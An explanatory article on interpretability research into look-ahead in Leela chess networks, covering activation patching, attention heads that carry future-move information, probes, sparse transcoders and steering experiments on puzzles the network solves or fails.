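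The same pattern holds on average across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move lowers the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues set aside the altered square and the target of the 1st move, then took whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle. Patching that square lowers the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because the competing square is chosen for its large effect, while the 3rd-move square is fixed in advance.

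This makes it hard to argue that the network merely tends to use squares near the king or the capture. If it did, it should sometimes favour another such square, and the comparison would have detected that.

The effects vary a good deal around these averages. In the 2024 podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan asked how large an effect had to be before readers should accept the explanation. Jenner answered that the effects are usually large where they occur but do not occur consistently; some puzzles show none, even after the filtering. He thought there were reasonable explanations for many of the puzzles the team had inspected, but acknowledged that this might not convince others.

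Jenner and colleagues found no comparable evidence that the network represents the opponent's move. In most of the puzzles, that move has the same target square as the 1st move, so patching can't separate the two, but they found no strong effect in the remaining puzzles either. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. They also note that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the player's 1st move look worse. If anything, the move would look better, so a test that measures drops in the probability of a good move is poorly suited to detecting whether the network checks the opponent's replies.

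Still, this experiment bears on whether the network can reject a move. The knight move fails on the altered board, and Leela gives it a probability below 10%, while the weaker network gives it nearly the same probability as on the original board. The activations copied from h4 presumably carry the information that the rook move there no longer works, and inserting them lowers the knight move's probability on the original board. So the representation that supports a good move can also count against it when the follow-up fails. But the researchers selected altered boards on which Leela's probability had already fallen, which means their results can't show how often the network misses such a change and still recommends a losing move.

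### Heads that carry information between squares

If the network stores the rook move at h4, something must bring that information to g6, where the policy head can use it. Jenner and colleagues searched for the route by patching the output of one attention head at a time. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

In the knight puzzle, the head's weight with g6 as the query and h4 as the key controls how much information moves from h4 to g6. The corresponding weight, from the target of the 3rd move to the target of the 1st, is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of the dataset's puzzles. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because it lets a later move influence an earlier one.

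Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, a large effect for one of roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. The result also fits the patching experiment, where the 3rd-move square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st-move square matters most after layer 12.

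In most puzzles, though, removing the weight lowers the log odds by less than 1.5. The network may carry the same information in other ways, or may not need it. The head also seems to specialise in lines where the first two moves land on the same square. When they land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing this one, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may then be doing something else. Cruz (2025) extends the work to longer and alternative lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and also finds that L12H12 matters most when the first two moves share a target square.

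L12H12 can transmit the information that the rook belongs on h4, but the network must also work out what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues found a likely mechanism in heads whose attention follows the movements of one type of piece. In a knight head, for example, each square attends mostly to the squares a knight's move away. They inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the 15 layers. They found few queen heads and suspect that the network combines rook and bishop heads instead.

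To find out whether these heads help work out the consequences of the 3rd move, the researchers blocked information from flowing out of the move's target square to any square except the one the piece starts from. They did this only in the heads for the type of piece that would make the move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean that only d4, where the rook starts, could take in information from h4 through a rook head. The network could then still represent the rook's move from d4 to h4, but the rook heads could no longer carry the effects of a rook on h4 to the rest of the board.

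The knight puzzle is only an illustration, since it ends in mate on the 3rd move. The experiment used puzzles with longer principal variations, which leave something to work out after the 3rd move. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

For a rook, this intervention sets about 1,800 weights to zero, 63 in each of 29 heads, rather than just one. Because it is so large, the two controls are essential. They show that the damage depends on matching the right heads to the right square. The heads probably also have simpler uses, such as registering which pieces are under attack now. The experiment shows that they matter for a piece that has yet to arrive, but not that this is their main function.

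These results all concern the policy head, but the value head shares the 15 layers beneath it. Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions while measuring the value head's log odds of a win and found similar results, except that one additional attention head, L14H3, was also important. The network's estimate of the game's outcome thus depends on much of the same information about the 3rd move as its choice of the 1st move does.

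### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

The interventions show that the 3rd-move square holds important information, but not directly that this information represents a move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe with a structure copied from the attention head L12H12. An attention head compares the activations of two squares and sets how much information passes from one to the other. The probe uses the same kind of comparison to predict where the 3rd move will land.

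The probe works in two steps. It starts from the target of the 1st move, t₁, which anyone can read off the network's own output. It then gives every square y on the board a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = exp(score(y)) / Σ_z exp(score(z))

Here t₃ is the target square of the 3rd move, h_y is the set of 768 activations for square y after a given layer, and h_t₁ is the set for the target square of the 1st move. The probe learns the bias c and the matrices U and V, which each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two lists of 32 numbers entry by entry and adding the results. In the knight puzzle, t₁ is g6, and a successful probe gives its highest score to h4.

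The second step uses the same formula, with its own U, V and c, to predict which square the piece will come from, given its target square. It uses the true target in training and the first step's prediction in testing. If the target is h4, the correct source square would be d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the 3rd move's target square rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. That is still above the under 2% expected from guessing among 64 squares, but most of the 92% depends on what the network learned in training. Sandmann and colleagues obtained about 90% when they repeated the experiment with the original network.

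Accuracy this high is possible only because of the filters. When the opponent has two good replies, the player's 3rd move depends on which one the opponent chooses, so no probe could reliably predict it. The 92% therefore applies to forced lines that the network solves, and is weak evidence of how clearly the network represents the future in an ordinary middlegame.

The probe also lacks the causal test that researchers have applied to Sokoban agents. When they edited those agents' activations so that a probe would predict a different plan, the agents' behaviour often changed to match. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often harmed its play, but that random changes could do similar harm. The team had no result showing that inserting a different future move changed the network's present move to match. The argument for look-ahead therefore combines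 the probe, which identifies the content as a future move, with the interventions, which show that the network relies on the square where that content is stored.

### What the experiments leave open

Each experiment follows a single line of play, so none shows search as defined earlier. The network could start from an attractive mate and choose a move that prepares it, or it could consider several possible first moves and judge each by its best continuation. Jenner told Filan that the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. In a few hand-made positions with two routes to mate, the network seemed to represent both, but the team did not test this systematically.

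In the post, Jenner also describes the possibility that the network follows one promising line, finds that it is bad, and falls back on a "safe" alternative without examining it. This would be only a partial check, since looking ahead could rule out a move but the replacement would come from a safety prior. Jenner strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares several lines, but the paper doesn't claim to have shown this.

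It is also unclear how general the mechanism is. One reader of the post argued that the network could have memorised the pattern behind the knight sacrifice and the conditions under which it works, in which case h4 would matter because it is one of those conditions. Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a continuum, with Leela probably somewhere in the middle, and that the attention heads suggest a mechanism shared across many kinds of position. The piece-movement heads are the best evidence for this reply, since the same rook heads matter wherever the rook is due to move.

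The choice of puzzles limits the conclusions further. The effects are generally much weaker when the first two moves land on different squares, so the headline figures mainly reflect sacrifices. Jenner also reported informally that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and noted that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. Jenner guessed, in conversation with Filan, that some look-ahead is always running but that simpler cues often determine the move first. Solved puzzles also can't show whether look-ahead guarantees a good choice. Sandmann and colleagues later found the same mechanisms at work in puzzles that the network gets wrong.

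The experiments also don't show where the look-ahead came from. The network learned from a search that certainly examined third moves, but Jenner and colleagues did not train a comparison network on the same positions without the search's visit shares. A network trained only to predict the moves played or the final results of the same games might have developed the same representations. The paper therefore shows that a distilled policy can look ahead, but not that distillation transferred the ability.

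The paper identifies a place where the network stores the 3rd move, one route by which that information reaches the 1st move, and a set of heads that help work out the consequences of moves. It doesn't explain how the network finds the rook move to h4, or what computation turns the prospect of mate into a higher probability for the knight move. Jenner was surprised that the team could find decent evidence of look-ahead while understanding so little of how the network worked.

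Jenner and colleagues called their findings an existence proof of learned look-ahead in neural networks in the first version of the paper, and clear evidence of it in the published version. They see the findings as contributing to the debate over whether networks learn real algorithms or only large collections of rules of thumb. They also suggest that researchers could use networks like Leela to study the risks of learned optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some goal.

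In the post, Jenner judged the results more modestly, as scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". Much of the concern about learned search involves systems that represent their objective explicitly, so that the same search could serve a different goal. Jenner thought it unlikely that Leela represents its objective this way. Chess is also unusually favourable for studying look-ahead, because its rules are exact and stronger engines can supply the correct line for comparison. Even in chess, Jenner doubted that the results could settle whether the network is trying to win or pursuing another objective that usually coincides with winning.

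## How far ahead Leela's network looks, and whether it examines replies

The 3rd-move experiments covered only a short stretch of a single line of play. A search would also follow longer lines, compare alternatives and examine the opponent's replies. Cruz tested the same network for all three. The network often looks ahead to the 5th move, and two different lines can both affect its choice. There is much less evidence that it examines replies.

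### Longer lines

The third move matters most when the first two moves land on the same square, so Cruz sorted puzzles by where the pieces land. Each move gets a digit, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn takes it there (1 again) and the rook lands on h4 (2), so the puzzle is in set 112. In set 123, all three moves land on different squares. An M in front of the digits marks lines that end in mate and an N marks the others, so the knight puzzle also belongs to M112. The notation ignores the squares that pieces leave, because patching those had a negligible effect.

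Cruz then patched the target square of the 5th move in puzzles with longer lines. In most sets this lowered the odds of the right 1st move, but the size of the effect depended on how the last three moves fitted together:

| Last three moves | What happens | Example | Effect of patching the 5th-move square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
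| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The order was the same for the 3rd move and roughly the same for the 7th. Cruz suggests that the network applies one general mechanism at several distances. The effect may be weak in ACC lines because capturing a piece that has just moved is often routine.

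The 7th move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. In set 1123456, a probe's accuracy fell with distance, and for the 7th move it was only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Patching the 7th-move square had a small effect. But these results may understate the network's range. To select the 2,200 seven-move puzzles, Cruz required the network to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves but set no such condition for later ones, so some of the probe's errors may come from lines that the network would not have followed to the end.

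Which attention heads matter also depends on the type of puzzle. L12H12, which carries information from the 3rd-move square to the 1st, does the same for the 5th move in sets such as 11223. It matters most in lines that end in mate. L12H17, in the same layer, is more active when no mate is near, and it matters more than L12H12 when the 5th move returns to the square of the 1st. In sets 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 therefore seems to specialize in mating sacrifices, but even there, two five-move sets, 12334 and 12344, do not behave as Cruz's hypothesis predicts.

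Networks can solve puzzles that run beyond this range. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested BT4, a later and larger Leela network, on mating puzzles without search. BT4 solved 97% of mates in two, 78% of mates in four and 71% of mates in five. A mate in four takes 7 moves in the count used here, and a mate in five takes 9. BT4 may look further ahead than Cruz could detect in the older network, or it may often find the right first move without representing the mate.

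### Two lines at once

To find out whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz searched about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles for positions where the network split its probability mainly between two lines. It had to give at least 30% to each of two 1st moves, and then, in each line, at least 70% each to one reply and one 3rd move. The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded puzzles whose solution ended in mate, because the network seems to treat those differently.

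Only 609 puzzles remained. In each, one of the two lines was the solution. Lichess puzzles have a single winning move, so the other line was inferior even though the network rated it about as highly.

In puzzles with two lines, A and B, the odds of A's first move rose when Cruz patched the target square of B's first move. Patching the target of B's third move often did the same. Patching A's targets had the opposite effect. The network's choice between the two first moves therefore depends partly on what it represents about the moves that follow each. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the detailed results come from four sets of only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

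Cruz's experiment suggests that the network generates more than one plan, but it's unclear whether the network also evaluates their outcomes and selects the best, as the earlier definition of search requires. The softmax alone can make A more likely when B weakens, even if the two lines never interact inside the network. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 48% and all other moves share 4%. If patching lowers B's logit by 1 and leaves A's unchanged, A's probability rises to 69% and its log odds rise by 0.88. Cruz reports log odds, which can't distinguish this effect from an internal comparison. A change in A's raw logit would be better evidence that the lines interact.

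The attention patterns mostly suggest that the lines don't interact. L12H12 carried information from the 3rd move to the 1st within each line, with little sign of exchange between lines. Some exchange appeared in a few positions that Cruz composed by hand, each with two mates in two. The network sometimes missed both mates in these positions, so they may be unlike anything in its training data.

The network could still be doing a simple search over two lines that never interact if it scored each by where it led and the softmax picked the higher score. It is hard to show that the scores reflect predicted outcomes, because a learned pattern that includes a particular follow-up square could respond to patching in the same way. Cruz acknowledges that the study can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The puzzles also provide little evidence of how well the network rejects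 inferior lines, because Cruz selected cases in which it had failed to reject one.

Jenner described to Filan an informal test that avoids part of the softmax problem by using the value head, which doesn't score moves against each other. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating sequence, the team intervened on one of the first moves, and the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they intervened on both, the evaluation collapsed. Jenner compared this to a logical "or" or a maximum. A search would also take a maximum over the player's own options.

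Two routes whose effects simply add could produce a similar result if the team measured the probability of winning. Suppose each route adds 3 to the log odds of a win in an otherwise even position. The probability would be 99.8% with both routes, 95% with one and 50% with neither.

### Separate support for each move

Lin and colleagues studied the question of alternatives by breaking BT4's computation into small parts. For each layer, they trained one sparse approximation of the attention module and another of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each square separately.

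The approximation of an MLP is called a transcoder. It computes 16,384 features for each square, keeps the 30 with the largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = Top-30(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the MLP's input for one square, z is the list of feature activations, and ŷ approximates the MLP's output. The W terms are learned weights and the b terms are learned biases. For attention, the researchers used Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), in which each feature has its own attention pattern and carries a single number between squares.

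Keeping so few features is useful because people can often interpret them. One feature, for example, is active exactly where the opponent has a knight. Three chess players rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how consistently features responded to one kind of situation. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the MLP's original neurons. The approximations explain more than 60% of the variance in each module's output, but the features could still miss important computations.

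For a given move, the researchers removed one feature's contribution at a time and measured the change in the move's probability. The most influential features, together with their effects on one another, form what the paper calls a reasoning pathway. Three metrics compare the pathways of the network's two favourite moves:

- Path overlap is the number of features that both pathways share, divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 7.05%, which means that the moves shared about 13 of their 100 most influential features. It was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.39% when it was torn. Randomly chosen sets of features would overlap by 0.17%.
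- Path cohesion measures how much removing an earlier feature changes the later features in the same pathway, as a share of their activation. It was 67.1% when the network strongly preferred one move.
- Path coupling measures the same effect between the two pathways. It was 1.8% in those positions.

Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. It fits Cruz's finding that two lines can be processed in parallel, but neither overlap nor coupling shows that the pathways contain future moves. The policy head computes each move's logit from two squares, so different moves would tend to depend on different features even in a network that never looked ahead. Overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square, as expected under this explanation.

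The low coupling also suggests that candidates seldom suppress one another inside the network and compete mostly in the final softmax. But an average over all pairs of features could hide a few strong connections.

### The missing replies

A network that compares attractive lines can still choose an unsafe move if it doesn't account for the opponent's best reply. In patching experiments, Cruz found no set of puzzles in which the target square of the opponent's replies (the 2nd and 4th moves) had a significant direct role, unless the player's own moves used the same square. Jenner and colleagues had reported the same for the 2nd move.

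By contrast, Cruz's probes decoded both players' moves with high accuracy in set 12345, where every move lands on a new square. Accuracy was generally highest after layer 13. Part of the accuracy for the 2nd move may come from regularities in the puzzles, since the probe also did relatively well on a network with random weights.

The opponent's 4th move was harder to read than the player's 5th. This is surprising if the network works through a line in order, because the right 5th move should depend on the 4th. One possible reason is that a strong threat often works against several defences, so the player's follow-up is predictable even when the opponent's reply is not. A network could then learn the follow-up without settling on any particular reply.

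Jenner and colleagues offered two explanations for the missing effect of replies, and Cruz suggested a third:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is too obvious to need much computation | Patching should matter more when the reply is hard to find | Cruz found no effect even in puzzles not filtered for obvious replies |
| The network stores the reply indirectly | Probes should find it, and interventions elsewhere should affect the choice | Probes do find it, and Lin and colleagues' case studies give some support |
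| Hiding the best reply does not make the 1st move look worse | Hiding a refutation should make a bad move more likely, and inserting one should make a good move less likely | Lin and colleagues inserted a possible reply in one position |

The first explanation does not easily account for the results on the longer puzzles. The original filter required the 2nd move to be obvious but not the 4th, and Cruz's seven-move puzzles did not require either to be obvious. The opponent's squares still had no significant direct role. But Cruz did not sort the puzzles by how hard each reply was to find, and many replies in tactical puzzles are forced.

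If the second explanation is right, patching one square at a time could miss the opponent's reply because the network represents it across several squares or on the target square of the first move. Jenner recalled noticing an attention head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team never studied it systematically.

The third explanation matters most for safety checks. A researcher could test for such a check by taking an attractive move that fails to a single reply, hiding that reply, and seeing whether the network then chooses the move, but neither study did this.

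Their data may nevertheless include some cases where patching inserted a refutation. On some altered boards, the original move presumably fails because the opponent has a new reply. Copying activations from the square of that reply would carry information about the reply into the original position. Both studies grouped such squares with all the others, so their averages can't show whether this happened.

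### A reply that counts against a move

Lin and colleagues' main case study comes closer to this test. White can mate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't take the queen because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives the mating move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7.

A feature in the first layer marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. In this position, it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the mating move's probability fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, a drop of about 1.4 in log odds. A later feature that marks mating targets for the player's queen or rook fell by 31.5%, and one that marks the knight blocking the rook fell to zero.

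In this position, information about a possible reply can count heavily against an attractive move, which is part of what a safety check needs. But the feature describes which squares the rook covers now, so although it could help the network avoid putting a piece on a defended square, it could not by itself find a reply that becomes possible only because the player's move opens a line. The intervention also left the move with about a third of its original probability, so it did not rule the move out. Lin and colleagues don't report copying an unrelated feature to h7, which would have shown how much of the drop was specific to rook coverage.

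Other features represent threats, including two in the second layer that are active where the opponent's queen threatens mate. A hand-written definition of such threats held in 67% of the cases where one of these features was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fitted the definition. In one example, the other feature contributes to a queen check on c4 that also stops a threatened mate. In another position, the pathway connects a threat by the opponent's queen and rook against h7 to a knight move that guards the square.

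A threat of this kind already exists before the player moves, whereas a refutation depends on the move the player is considering. In two further examples, the network comes closer to representing replies to a candidate move. In what appears to be the same knight sacrifice that Jenner and colleagues used, the pathway includes the black pawn's control of g6 as well as the rook's later attack from h4. This supports the idea of indirect storage, since the network seems to record the pawn's possible capture as a property of the knight's landing square. In a harder position, the pathway for a knight sacrifice on e5 includes a likely queen reply on e7. But the network chose the sacrifice in both cases, so neither example shows a reply causing it to reject a move.

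The researchers intervened on a threat feature once, in the mating position. They took a feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen and copied it from g2 to g7, which made the pawn capture on g7 look riskier. The capture's probability fell only from 35.8% to 32.6%.

White's pawn on g2 had a much larger effect, although it has no part in the mate. Removing the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 90.6%, nearly the same as taking the pawn off the board. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's defence seem stable and biases the network towards cautious moves, a bias they call "defensive fixation". This resembles the preference for safe moves that Sandmann and colleagues found in the late layers of the older network.

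The effect is clear, but its explanation is less certain. Lin and colleagues traced part of it to a feature for queen exchanges that seems to indicate whether White's queen is protected. Suppressing that feature directly raised the mating move's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with the 62-point increase. They also don't report removing a feature for an opponent's mate threat to see whether BT4 would then allow the mate.

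## Correct moves that the network finds and then rejects

Jenner and Cruz mostly studied puzzles that Leela's network solves, so their results show little about what happens to look-ahead when the network fails. Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network's failures and found thousands of puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the right move but later layers replace it, usually with a quieter one.

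The first version of their paper, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, appeared in August 2025 and described how the network's preferences change from layer to layer. The version revised in late 2026, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, also tests whether look-ahead still works in the puzzles the network fails and examines what overrides it.

### Reading a move from every layer

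Leela's network normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer, but the logit lens can extract them after every layer. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes the method as sending a layer's activations through the output stage as if they came from the last layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for language models.

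The lens relies on the residual stream, a running total of activations to which each transformer layer adds its output. Activations from halfway through the network therefore have roughly the same format as those at the end. Applying the lens to an intermediate layer shows what the network would choose if all later layers added nothing.

Leela's network complicates this because it normalises the stream (rescales it to a standard mean and spread) after every addition:

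h′ = LayerNorm(a × h + Attention(h))

h_next = LayerNorm(a × h′ + MLP(h′))

Here h is the stream as it enters a layer, and a is a constant of about 2.34. Most modern language models normalise only a copy of the stream, so one final normalisation is enough before the output stage. In Leela, using only a final normalisation would skip rescalings that the policy head depends on. Sandmann and colleagues therefore passed the activations through the remaining layers with the Attention and MLP terms set to zero. They kept the learned scales of the normalisations but dropped the learned offsets. Keeping the offsets changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

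Some other versions of the lens use an extra decoder for each layer, trained to reproduce the network's final answer. Such a decoder would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that this study was designed to find.

The network was trained to choose moves only from its final layer, so the policies read from intermediate layers could have been meaningless. To test this, the researchers held a tournament between policies read from different layers. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, and the policy read after layer 14 is the network's normal output.

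| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The rating rose at every layer, which suggests the readings reflect real progress. It began to rise steeply at layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12.

### A mate that disappears

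In one puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The lens gives these probabilities:

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen takes g3 | 15.0% | 12.3% | 8.2% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
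| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

The correct move already has the highest probability at layer 0, but this is weak evidence that the network has found it. Layer 0 gives 98% of its probability to four queen captures, three of which lose badly, so it seems to favour queen captures in general. By layer 12 the network has separated the good capture from the bad ones. The last two layers then cut the good capture's probability from 88% to 6%.

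The network's final choice is the retreat to c8. Stockfish, a leading chess engine the researchers used to judge moves, estimates that this leaves Black nearly five pawns behind.

The last layer doesn't suppress every sacrifice. In the knight puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, the right move has a probability of 53% after layer 12 and 33% after layer 13, but the last layer raises it to 71%.

### 8,648 forgotten puzzles

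Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right first move is the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 such puzzles from Lichess, using filters similar to those in the original look-ahead study. A weaker network had to assign a probability below 5% to the right first move and above 70% to the opponent's reply. Leela's network also had to assign a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves in the principal variation when it reached them. It could therefore play the rest of the line correctly, even though it didn't choose the first move.

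In 98.3% of these puzzles, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network replaces it with a quiet move.

The filters select forcing lines that the network can follow, so the collection is not a representative sample of its mistakes. But in four other Leela networks of various sizes and training generations, intermediate layers also solved puzzles that the full network failed.

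### The look-ahead still works

An intermediate layer might rank the right move first by luck or because of a crude bias toward captures. To find out whether the network had calculated the line, the researchers repeated the three main look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

Patching the target squares of the 3rd and later moves again lowered the odds of the correct move much more than patching other squares did. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the 3rd-move square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test.

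They also removed the single attention weight through which L12H12 connects the 3rd-move square to the 1st. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the mating puzzle, it reduced the final probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore still raising the probability of the right move in the final output, but not enough to make it the network's top choice.

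Probes decoded the 3rd move correctly in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the two sets of puzzles, because probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten set.

It is harder to show that look-ahead put the right move on top in the first place. For this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led after layer 13, and removed connections before reading that layer:

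| Connection removed | Right move lost the lead |
|---|---|
| 3rd-move square to 1st-move square, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| 3rd-move square to 1st-move square, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

In a substantial share of these puzzles, then, the right move ranked first because of look-ahead. These figures are lower bounds, since the same information may travel by other routes. But in some of the remaining puzzles, the move may have ranked first for simpler reasons, as it did at layer 0 in the mating puzzle.

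The layer at which the right move loses its lead also varies. In 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles (44%), the right move still led after layer 13. In the other 56%, another move had overtaken it before the last layer.

### Late layers prefer cautious moves

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to safety priors. Safety here means playing cautiously by preserving material, avoiding sacrifices and preferring quiet moves, even though the cautious move may well lose. It does not refer to preventing harm outside the game.

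To measure caution, they borrowed terms from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine that scored positions with hand-written formulas. Each term assigns a number to one feature of a position, such as the safety of a king or the threats against a player's pieces. They then calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change that number:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) × [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here, s is the current position, s_m is the position after move m, c is the feature, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives m. Suppose one layer gives 70% to a move that improves the safety of the moving side's king by 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and 30% to an attack that reduces it by 30. The layer's preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30, or +5. If a later layer gives the same moves 90% and 10%, its preference is +15.

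The researchers averaged these preferences over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. They focused on the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, and the threats made by each side. The early and middle layers favoured moves that exposed the opponent's king and created threats. From about layer 11, the network increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

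This shift happens in the same layers where the network's playing strength rises most, and stronger players presumably make fewer reckless attacks, so it is not a fault in itself. It shows that later layers are more cautious on average, but not that caution causes them to reject the right move in a particular puzzle.

### Steering against caution

For evidence of cause, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activations to make it care less about a feature. They first found the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase the full network's preference for that feature. They averaged this direction over positions from ordinary games, not puzzles, and over all 64 squares. They then added a multiple of it to the activations of every square:

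h′ = h + k × H × v

Here v is the unit-length direction, H is the average length of the layer's activation vectors, and k sets the strength. A negative k reduces the feature's influence on the network.

The best result came from an intervention after layer 13 that made the network give less priority to reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. To avoid overstating the improvement, the researchers chose the intervention's strength on a random half of the puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and averaged over 200 such splits.

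Steering with k fixed at −0.5 made the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the separate collection, which was not used to choose k.

The steering changes every square by the same vector, which is about half as long as a typical activation vector, and uses no information about the solution. Its success in so many puzzles therefore suggests that the rejections share a cause. But there are several reasons to doubt that the cause is caution alone.

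Steering also helped on puzzles that no layer had solved. In the general set, it solved 34.4% of these, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Since it solved 519 in total, these percentages imply about 280 forgotten puzzles and about 240 others. Almost half of the gain therefore did not come from restoring a move that an earlier layer had ranked first. Caution may have kept the right move from ranking first at any layer in those puzzles. But bold moves may also be likely to be right in puzzles, whether or not the network has seen the solution.

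Puzzle solutions are often checks, captures and sacrifices, so a feature could seem to measure caution when it only identifies such forceful moves. To test this, the researchers measured how well each of 31 Stockfish features distinguished forceful moves from other candidates. Features that distinguished them better also tended to work better for steering, with correlations of about 0.4. However, three of the four safety-related features worked better than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other features. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than predicted.

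Steering with other features, such as those that score particular pieces, also beat steering in random directions, but the gains were smaller and less consistent. When the researchers ran the selection procedure on all the features, it selected a safety-related one in all 200 splits. In 180 of them, that feature was the opponent's threats at layer 13.

Another experiment supports the idea that steering weakens a late override. Steering after layer 2 to give more weight to the vulnerability of the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, although it caused 186 new failures. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovered, the right move's probability through the middle layers stayed close to what it was without steering. About three quarters of the improvement in log odds appeared in the last layer. If the steering had worked mainly by helping the network find better moves, the improvement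 should have appeared sooner.

Together, the experiments make it likely that general caution contributes to many of these failures. They don't establish that it explains all of the 71.7%, since a push towards boldness could produce the right move for other reasons. They also don't identify the features or connections that implement the caution, and the researchers tested steering on only one network. The solve rates come only from puzzles, so they don't show whether the steered network would play better games.

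### What the teacher would have chosen

The student could have learned to reject these moves because its teacher rejected them too. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by recomputing the training target for each forgotten puzzle, as they did for the solved ones. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, and it visited that move most often in 99.4% of the puzzles.

The student originally learned from searches guided by an earlier model, but the recomputed search used the student's own network, so it only approximates the original teacher. Still, the experiment shows that the same kind of search finds the correct move even when the network guiding it ranks another move higher. One search setting treats each unvisited move at the root as a certain win, so in practice the search visits every legal move at least once.

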